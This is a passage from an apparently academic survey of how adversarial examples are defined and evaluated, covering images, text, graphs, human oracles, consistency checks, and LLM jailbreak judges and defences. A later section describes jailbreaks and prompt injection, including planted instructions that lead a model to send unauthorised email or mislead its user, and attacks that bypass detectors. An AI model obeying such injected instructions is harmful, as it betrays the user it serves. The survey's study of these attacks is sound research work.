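The ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are large, and a single stroke can change a digit's class. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to changes of that size. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03.

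Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the assumption at that limit. They trained a network that correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The second figure was the best robust accuracy at the time. AutoAttack fooled the network on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

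Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and rating their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The researchers called 39% of the invalid images deceptive, because most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object in them.

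The headline figures follow from these counts:

- The people were right on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images on average. If they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that didn't fool the network, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.
- Without the 727 invalid images, 9,273 remain. The network's 7,371 correct answers are 79.49% of these, compared with 73.71% of the full set.

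So about 28% of the network's apparent errors were on images that had not kept their true label. Removing them lowers the error count substantially, but the other 72% are still mistakes on images where at least some judges could see the original class.

A separate calculation by Bartoldson and colleagues gave a similar limit. They fitted formulas to the results of many training runs, which predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and ideal training data. If about a tenth of attacked images no longer show their original class, a network that classifies images as people do can't score much above 90% on the original labels. The match is suggestive, but the 90% prediction is a long extrapolation and the estimate of a tenth depends on three people.

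The study's limitations affect its figures in different directions. There were few judges, and the human judges belonged to the team that had trained the network. Their average accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same images was below 90%, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack. On the other hand, the rule for validity is lenient, because an image passes if one person confidently gives the original label, even if the other three judges see something else.

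The estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would have read the other 7,371 images correctly, so it is too high if they would have misread some of them. If an attack changed what one of these images showed but the network kept its answer, the result is an invariance-based example, which the benchmark scores as a success. The study couldn't find any such examples, because the judges saw only images that had fooled the network.

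How often labels change also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. To fool a robust network, an attacker may have to add something that looks like another class, such as the outline of a dog. The assumption that a small change keeps the true label may therefore become less reliable as networks improve, even if the limit on the size of the change stays the same. The same problem occurs in adversarial training. In one example, the weaker attack used for training turned a horse into something that could be a horse or a dog, but the network would still have had to label it "horse".

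More true labels change when the limit on the size of the change is larger, as in Sharif and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 images altered to mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. They also cite a patterned change of 16/255 that made an ImageNet cat look like the print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

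Progress on the benchmark has since been slow. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in a trained network's internal activations. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, in July 2026 and found that this network was still the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed. However, none of those models dates from after 2024. The leaderboard's scores use the original labels, so they count invalid images as errors.

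Later tests with people have given mixed results, partly because they used different kinds of change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people classify photographs under geometric masks, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. The masks are easy to see but leave the label intact. By contrast, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), part of a dispute over a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", reports that a lecture audience agreed with the attack's target label at 8/255.

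The largest recent study concerns robust networks rather than small changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which a pair of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The design makes this result almost inevitable, because whichever answer a person picks, one network of the pair agrees and the other doesn't, so the average over the four networks has to be 50%.

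The results from 17 other robust networks on the same pictures are a better test, because the researchers hadn't used those networks to make the pictures. The networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So training networks to keep their answers under small changes hasn't taught them to put the boundaries between classes where people do.

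### Sentences

Any change to a sentence is visible, so attacks on text depend even more on the claim that the meaning stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that an attack may have to meet, depending on the situation: keeping the original meaning, staying grammatical, changing few characters, and looking unaltered to a reader.

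TextFooler and GeneticAttack are two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. One reviewer wrote that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which switched the classifier's output from positive to negative. A reader might well agree that the altered review is negative.

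People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

They then made a stricter version of TextFooler. It accepts a new word only if automatic measures rate both the word and the whole sentence as very similar to the original, and if the grammar checker finds no new errors. They set the similarity thresholds by asking people. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT, a widely used language model, on three sets of reviews and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another:

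| Dataset | Success, original attack | Success, stricter attack | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (film review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

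Removing the grammar check would have raised the stricter attack's success rate on Yelp only from 5.3% to 5.8%, while removing the limit on word similarity would have raised it to 74.6%. Most of the original attack's success therefore came from replacing words with others that weren't close in meaning.

The experiment by Morris and colleagues shows that the reported success rates depended on a loose standard of similarity. It doesn't measure how often the true label changed, so it doesn't show that about 80% of the original examples had a new one. A review can change its meaning and still be positive, and strict thresholds also reject some harmless substitutions. The label can also change while the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

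Some examples do meet the stricter rules. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changed its answer to positive when "film" became "films".

### Graphs

People can't easily check labels in a graph by looking at it. A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, and a graph neural network might classify each research paper in a citation network by subject. Attackers usually have a limit on the number of links they can add or remove. Most nodes have few links, so even a small limit can let an attacker replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

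Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided the need for human judges by generating their own graphs. Each node belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The probability that two nodes are linked depends on whether they share a class, and each node's features are drawn from a bell curve for its class. Since the researchers chose all the probabilities, they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after any attack, and they used this calculation as the reference classifier.

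As a simplified example, suppose that links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, and ignore everything except a node's existing links. A node with two neighbours in class A is then 16 times as likely to belong to A as to B. If an attacker adds three neighbours from B, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of B. A network that still predicts A passes the usual robustness test, even though B is now the more likely class.

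Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust at a node if it agrees with the reference on the original graph and keeps its answer after an allowed change that alters the reference's answer. This is the invariance-based definition with a calculated label instead of a human one. For most nodes, the usual limits on changes allowed many graphs in which the node's most likely class was different. Every network they tested was over-robust, and over-robustness made up a considerable part of the robustness found by the usual measure. The same networks also had ordinary adversarial examples.

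Networks that also used the known labels of other nodes were much less over-robust, without losing accuracy or resistance to ordinary attacks. Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, the most accurate classifier possible has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples by their definitions. As in Suggala and colleagues' work, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict once the definition accounts for changes in the true label.

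The ground truth here is the most likely class given the altered graph, which isn't always the right standard. If someone adds false citations to a chemistry paper, the original label is still correct, as it was for the smudged postcode, and a network should keep predicting "chemistry". But if the links themselves determine the class, as when the task is to find which community a person now belongs to, the network should change its prediction. Over-robustness is a fault only in this second case.

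### What a smaller limit costs

Making ε small enough that the true label can't change avoids this problem. Invariance-based examples then don't exist within the limit, and the three formulas agree wherever the model was right about the original. Under Goodfellow's rule that ε should preserve the class, a class change at 0.4 shows that researchers chose too large an ε for MNIST, not that norm balls are useless.

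The first drawback is that the test leaves out more of the harmless changes, such as the random noise of 0.3 on Goodfellow's 4. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with a limit of 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 0% against attacks of size 0.3, and one trained with a limit of 0.2 reached only 6%. Some attacks of that size change the true label, but when a person altered digits by hand at 0.3 to try to change their labels, most of the digits kept them.

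A single limit also has to be small enough for the input that is easiest to turn into another class. At a limit of 0.3, hand editing changed the class of about a quarter of the digits, so the limit is too large for those even if it is safe for many others. Nobody knows the exact safe limit for either group, because failing to change a digit's class doesn't prove it can't be done.

A smaller limit in training also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour outside that limit. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to miss the changes of class in their relabelled digits. Those digits lie well outside the ball used in training, so the result doesn't invalidate tests at the smaller limit. But a network can pass a valid test and still be worse than an undefended one at detecting real changes of class beyond the limit. The finding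 comes from the same few dozen digits as the agreement figures.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the limit and removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This makes the score more accurate without excluding larger harmless changes. However, an attack creates new altered images for each network it targets, and an image may stay valid when one network is attacked but become invalid when another is. Someone would have to judge the altered images again for each new network.

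## Who or what can serve as the oracle

An oracle has to judge altered inputs better than the model it tests. A sandbox can do this for malicious PDFs because it runs each file and records what the file does. For images and text, the oracle is usually a group of people, who may be wrong or disagree, and for some tasks nobody knows the correct answer.

### Images that mislead people

Elsayed and colleagues showed people each altered photograph only briefly, and the changes were large enough to see, at 32 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. Most participants were less accurate on these pictures than on controls with the perturbation turned upside down, including 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, both permitted answers were wrong. For example, people had to label a picture of an aeroplane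 as a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered it to make networks classify it as a dog. People in this condition chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that, with the same design and the same numbers of participants, the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. When people had unlimited time to sort cats and dogs, they still made more errors on the attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the control pictures (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that these large perturbations may have covered parts of the picture that people needed to see.

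They therefore ran three more experiments with changes of only 2 to 16 steps, no time limit and nearly 400 participants each. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side. In one experiment, the first version might be perturbed to make networks see a cat, and the second to make them see a truck. People had to say which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With changes of 2 steps, they chose the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. With all sizes of change combined, people chose it on 55% to 57% of trials.

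This effect is small but reliable. It doesn't mean that people misclassified the pictures, because neither choice contradicted what the photograph showed. People made few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures. None of the three formulas would count such a picture as adversarial for people, because people's label for it stays the same and is correct.

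Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered pictures in ways that changed how people labelled them. Their 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals. They limited each alteration to an ℓ2 distance of 30, which, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. Random noise of that size doesn't affect what people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

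Perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. In a separate experiment, the perturbations were made to push answers towards a particular animal, and people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The 60% is the stronger evidence. Participants could not answer "can't tell", so they would have guessed if the attack had made the pictures unreadable. Eight in nine of those guesses (89%) would have missed the original animal. To make people choose the target, the attack had to add something that looked like the target. Exposure time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, but Gaziv and colleagues don't report what people say after a long look.

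When people serve as the oracle, the answers they are allowed to give can affect the result. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels machines give adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. They concluded that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to nearly chance. People used as an oracle therefore need to be able to say that a picture shows none of the classes, or they will label pictures in which they see nothing.

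### The depicted object or human judgement

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that most people who glance at it see a cat, and a network also answers "cat". Whether the picture is adversarial for people, for the network or for neither depends on what makes a label true:

| Source of the true label | True label | People who say "cat" | A network that answers "cat" | A network that answers "dog" |
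|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal in front of the camera | Dog | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| What most people say after a glance | Cat | Right | Right | Wrong |
| What people say with unlimited time, if they settle on "dog" | Dog | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Gaziv and colleagues count people's "errors" against the label of the unaltered picture, as in the first row. This applies the corrupted-instance formula to people, which makes their result a weakness in human vision. By the standard in the second row, the same result shows that an ℓ2 limit of 30 doesn't preserve labels, so the network's changed answer was not an error.

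The first row suits tasks in which a real object matters, such as a car's camera detecting a dog in the road. But it gives odd results for large changes, because someone could repaint the whole picture as a cat and the label would still be "dog". It also gives no label to a picture without an original object. Gaziv and colleagues started some pictures from random noise, and people still chose the intended animal about 70% of the time.

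The oracle in the second row suits tasks such as tagging pictures for people to search, where a label is useful if it matches what users see. It can't reveal mistakes that most people share.

Elsayed and colleagues follow the third row, treating people who see a picture only briefly as the system under attack and people with unlimited time as the oracle. Their changes generally left the class clear to anyone who looked for long enough, so they could say that they had fooled people rather than changed the picture's true class. This works only if people with unlimited time are reliable. Elsayed and colleagues write that an attack on those viewers would need a better source of truth than people's labels.

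### Pictures on which everyone agrees

Even with unlimited time, people often disagree about unusual pictures. Song and colleagues generated images from scratch, and all five labellers agreed on only a little over 40% to a little over 50% of them, depending on the dataset. A majority vote gives the rest a label, but a model that gives the minority's label hasn't clearly made a mistake.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that would exclude disputed pictures. A defender submits a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers can study its code and weights and submit any picture. One confident mistake defeats the model, and the defender whose model is the first to go undefeated for 90 days wins a large prize. A model may abstain on every attack, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary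 pictures.

At least three people examine each submitted picture and say whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. The strongest answer, "definitely yes", also requires them to be confident that no other labeller will guess "no". A picture is valid only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Every labeller answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.
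- The object fills at least half of the picture.
- The whole object is inside the frame, with nothing in front of it.
- The object is real. Paintings, toys and sculptures don't count, although a photorealistic rendering does.

A defender who finds an accepted picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board, which can consult more labellers or decide for itself. Before awarding the main prize, the board also checks every picture that the labellers rejected, in case one of them was a valid attack.

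The unanimity rule makes the accepted labels very reliable if labellers make mistakes independently. If each of three people has a 5% chance of making the same mistake, all three will make it on average only once in 8,000 pictures. This calculation does not hold for a picture that misleads most people in the same way, as Gaziv and colleagues' pictures did at short exposures.

The rule also rejects many pictures that have an obvious label. If each labeller has a 90% chance of being certain about a picture, a panel of three will accept it 73% of the time, but a panel of ten only 35% of the time. Pictures of a bird behind a twig, a distant bird or a bicycle partly outside the frame are all invalid, although most people would label them easily. A model could get all of these wrong and still win. It would also go unpenalised for confidently labelling an ambiguous picture "bird" when it should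 have abstained.

These exclusions are reasonable for a contest with a large prize, because a single disputed picture could decide who wins. They would be a poor way to judge a car's vision system, which has to recognise pedestrians who are far away or half hidden by parked cars. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that models may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on a limited set of unambiguous tasks.

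### Using a second model to check meaning

An attack on a text classifier tries many versions of a sentence, and researchers often have a second model decide whether each version keeps the original meaning. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that this second model makes mistakes too. Such attacks usually count x' as a success if it meets two conditions:

F(x') ≠ F(x) and S(x, x') ≥ t,

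where F is the classifier, S is the second model's similarity score and t is the lowest score that counts as the same meaning. This is the prediction-change definition with a learned similarity score in place of a norm.

If S correctly accepts that x' keeps the original meaning and F changes its answer, Morris calls x' a first-order adversarial example. If S wrongly accepts a change of meaning, x' is a second-order example, and the flaw is in S whatever F answers. In one case, the classifier F, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, correctly judged that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When the shorter sentence became "Two women are standing down", F correctly changed its answer to "contradiction". The similarity model S accepted the new sentence as a paraphrase, so the usual count would record F's correct answer as an error.

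Morris tested how easily this happens by attacking the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words with their opposites while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. He compared the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) with BERTScore on three datasets, with three classifiers for each. His measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if a similarity model accepts many first-order examples before it accepts many second-order ones. USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. USE did better in all nine comparisons, although BERTScore had agreed better with people about translation quality in earlier tests. Agreement with people on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a measure will stay reliable under attack, as it was for LPIPS with images.

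At any given threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. Morris takes this as a sign that most reported examples may be real classifier errors. However, the two counts come from separate attacks, one substituting synonyms and the other opposites, and he assumes that the synonyms preserved the meaning. The comparison shows that it is harder to deliberately fool the similarity models than the classifiers, but it doesn't show what share of an ordinary attack's successes changed the meaning.

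Henderson and colleagues use a ratio instead of a yes-or-no decision about meaning. They divide the change in the model's output by the change in its input, call the result adversarial gain, and compare it with the gain between pairs of real inputs. A mistake is more likely when the gain is far above the normal range. When an attack added "cram cheesy" to a review that praised an actor's "best screen work", the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, with a gain of 1.34. The average for real reviews was 0.85, so the change was not far out of proportion, and a reader might agree that the praise had weakened. In text summarisation, the average gain was about 135 under attack and 2.2 for real data.

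The ratio needs no true label, but it needs a distance between sentences, which Henderson and colleagues mostly get from a neural network. In one example, the attack added the words "fiorentino brio" to a review, and the network calculated a distance of zero between the two versions. The gain was therefore infinite, which may be due as much to the distance measure as to the classifier.

### When nobody knows the answer

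The best chess and Go programs play better than any person, so people can't in general judge whether a program's move is right. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions where people still can. They added meaningless moves that left the position equivalent to the original, and searched for cases where the program then played a move that even a beginner could see was bad. Amateur players confirmed 90% of the examples. The method can reveal only such obvious blunders, because identifying a subtle mistake would require a judge stronger than the program.

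The rules of a game provide another oracle, because they determine who won. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, despite being trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The results are strong evidence that KataGo played badly in those games, but they don't identify the bad moves.

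*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Each check uses a rule of the form "if the inputs are related in way P, their true answers must be related in way Q". People have to verify the rule but not the answers. For example, a team that wins the World Cup must have survived the group stage, so a model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the team's real prospects are.

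If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong, because the true answers obey it. For example, a chess position and its mirror image, in which White and Black have swapped set-ups and it is the other side's turn, are equivalent for the player to move, so they have the same true value. Suppose a program rates one at 0.8 and the other at −0.2, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The ratings are 1.0 apart, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.5 or more. But the true value could be 0.8, −0.2 or some other number, so we can't tell from the check which rating is wrong.

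The prediction-change definition is the simplest check of this kind, where P is "x' is close to x" and Q is "the model gives x and x' the same label". If the model's answer changes but the true label doesn't, the model is wrong about x or x'. The definition always counts x' as the error, so it labels the altered 3 adversarial even though the model misclassified only the original.

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. All four compare positions that should have almost exactly the same rating:

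| Change to the position | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move the program recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

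Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it put the chance at 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

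The same approach works for forecasts, whose true answers nobody can know yet. Fluri and colleagues tested two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each one violated a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
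| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Repeating a question word for word also produced some disagreement, but this randomness explained less than a fifth of the large violations. In a legal task, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it to them if their criminal records had been worse.

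Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question satisfies the rules on opposites, rewording and Bayes, just as a constant classifier has no adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition. A model can also improve on one check while getting worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

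The method also depends on the rule being true for the inputs tested. GPT-4 wrote the reworded questions, and the researchers checked them by hand but accept that they may have missed some that describe a slightly different event, in which case two different forecasts could both be right.

### Language models and their judges

People usually write chatbot prompts from scratch, and most prompts have many acceptable responses. If A(x') is the set of acceptable responses to a prompt x', the error-region condition becomes "h(x') is not in A(x')". The other two formulas need an original input x, so they don't apply to a prompt written from scratch. For a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's safety rules, the developer's policy determines which responses belong in A(x'). A judge, often another language model, applies the policy to each response.

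Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problem is much less clearly defined for LLMs than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a measurable goal (a wrong label) and a measurable limit (such as 8/255 per pixel), but "harmful" output from an LLM has no formal definition.

The limit on the input has also lost its purpose. The right answer for an image depends on the image, and replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack, so researchers needed a norm ball to keep the image recognizable as a cat. A harmful response is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the prompt doesn't need to stay close to another one. Researchers no longer need to assume that the change preserves the label, but they also lose a common limit within which to compare attacks. It is also unclear what should count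 as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no meaningful new weakness.

Rando and colleagues also point out that many judges count every response that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing harmful. They add that people are better judges but still imperfect, because someone without expertise can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

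Recent measurements suggest that the choice of judge can matter more than the difference between two models. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 (the share of responses it flagged that most labellers also considered harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful responses that it flagged). Three general-purpose language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

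Suppose an attack produces 100 responses that people consider harmful. At these rates, the classifier would count about 117 successes, made up of 97 of the harmful responses and about 20 false alarms. The language model with the highest recall would count between 69 and 80, and the one with the lowest would count 6 or 7. The paper recommends correcting reported success rates for precision. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that a judge missed, so the lowest figure would still be about 6.

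*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 human-checked responses, found instead that standard judges significantly overestimate how often attacks succeed. It warns that a new attack may appear stronger only because it produces more responses that judges wrongly flag. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two models. Since some judges report too many successes and others too few, no single correction works for all of them.

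Judges' totals are sometimes closer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 responses unsafe, and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. On a larger set of about 3,150 responses in ten languages, GPT-4o rated 417 unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 478 unsafe. These totals are close enough for a rough estimate of how often a model fails, but they don't show that the judges agreed about individual responses. With totals of 136 and 150, people and GPT-4o could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 of the 300 responses. Those disagreements matter when an attacker needs only one harmful response.

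Rando and colleagues don't think every study needs a precise definition. Where the possible harm is clear and immediate, they think researchers should show that a model can be manipulated, even if nobody can say exactly how harmful the output is. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, as robustness within a norm ball was for images.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, often has a more precise goal. If the attacker wants the model to send an email without authorisation, a test environment can record whether the model sent it, so no judge has to interpret the model's words. The sandbox recorded which web addresses a PDF requested in the same way. Rando and colleagues note that such environments take a lot of resources to extend to new tasks and are still simulations.

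Rando and colleagues argue that it is difficult to establish that a model never reveals particular knowledge, because the same knowledge can take many forms. They are replying to one version of the view that researchers have rightly given up toy problems to study real attackers. This version holds that jailbreaks should be easier to define than image attacks, because some outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, are unacceptable in every context, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

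A precise goal lets researchers count successes reliably, but the count may leave out much of what they care about. A test that checks only for unauthorised emails would miss an injected instruction that makes a model give its user a misleading summary. Robustness within a norm ball had the same weakness, since digit classifiers could score well while ignoring changes that people could see.

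## Which defences count as working under each definition

A defence works if it leaves an attacker fewer adversarial examples to find, so the definition of an adversarial example affects the verdict on every defence. The definition can also shape a defence's design. A 2018 slide by Evans, headed "Definitions Suggest Defenses", used as its example a detector he had helped build.

### Adversarial training and certified models

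Adversarial training teaches a network to give altered inputs the label of the original, which is the correct output under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, this helps only if the allowed changes preserve the true label, so training with a larger limit on the changes can teach the network wrong labels.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of raising the perturbation limit used in training on CIFAR-10. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues with a limit of 8/255 classified 81% of unaltered images correctly. When they doubled the limit, this fell to 65%, while accuracy under attacks of size 16/255 rose from 16% to 27%. They blame conflicts in the training, such as the network having to learn the answer "frog" for a frog image that an attack had made look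 partly like a deer. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the rise to 27% is progress. Under the error-region definition, we can't tell how much of it is progress without knowing how many of the attacked images still showed their original class.

Adversarial training gives little protection against attackers who exceed the limit. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell to zero accuracy once the attacker could change the background freely.

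A certified model counts as a working defence under the prediction-change definition wherever its certificate holds. The error-region definition also requires that the model classify the original input correctly and that the true label stay the same throughout the certified ball. The certified digit network whose labels people disagreed with did not meet the second requirement. No certificate covers an attacker whose changes take the input outside the certified ball.

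### Feature squeezing

The detector on Evans's slides comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. They note that the ground truth for images depends on human perception, which is hard to model, so they adopt the usual distance-based definition. If every attack is a small change, then removing fine detail from the image should undo it. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the image as it arrives.
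2. Make "squeezed" copies and run the model on those too. One copy has fewer shades per pixel. In another, each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood.
3. Compare the class probabilities for each copy with those for the original image, and add up the differences. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image if the largest total is above a threshold.

Suppose the model gives an image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, but gives the squeezed copy 20% and 80%. The total is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which suggests an attack. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would reject about 5% of unaltered images. They then tested it on up to eleven attacks per dataset, by attackers who didn't know about the detector:

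| Dataset | Successful attacks detected | Unaltered images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of successful examples made with the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that it missed so many because this method makes larger changes than newer attacks do, and the detector's squeezers are suited to small changes.

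The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, which are altered images that the model still classified correctly. These aren't adversarial examples under the distance-based definition, and Xu and colleagues left them out of one accuracy measure because the correct output for them is unclear. They do count under OpenAI's 2017 definition, and flagging them is useful because an operator who notices failed attempts can block the attacker before one succeeds.

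Attackers who knew about the detector did much better. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked an earlier version by searching for images that fooled the model both with and without squeezing. They succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average detector score was lower for the attacked images (0.168) than for the unaltered ones (0.225).

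Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their final MNIST detector, which has a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded 68% of the time. They argued that this figure is a poor measure of robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount and often produced images that were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they clipped every pixel change to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. That probably understates what an attacker limited to 0.3 could do, because the search ignored the limit. Trimming its results afterwards can make an attack fail where a search within the limit might have succeeded.

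In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) then strengthened some standard attacks and beat the detector nearly every time on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, one attack always succeeded with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.07 (about 18/255). On MNIST, the attack they favoured succeeded 97% of the time at its strongest setting, and typically changed at least one pixel by almost the full range from black to white. They describe the distortion as minimal. Hardly any of these digits would count as adversarial examples under a limit of 0.3 per pixel, but many probably would under a definition that allows any digit people can still read. Neither paper reports asking people to read the digits.

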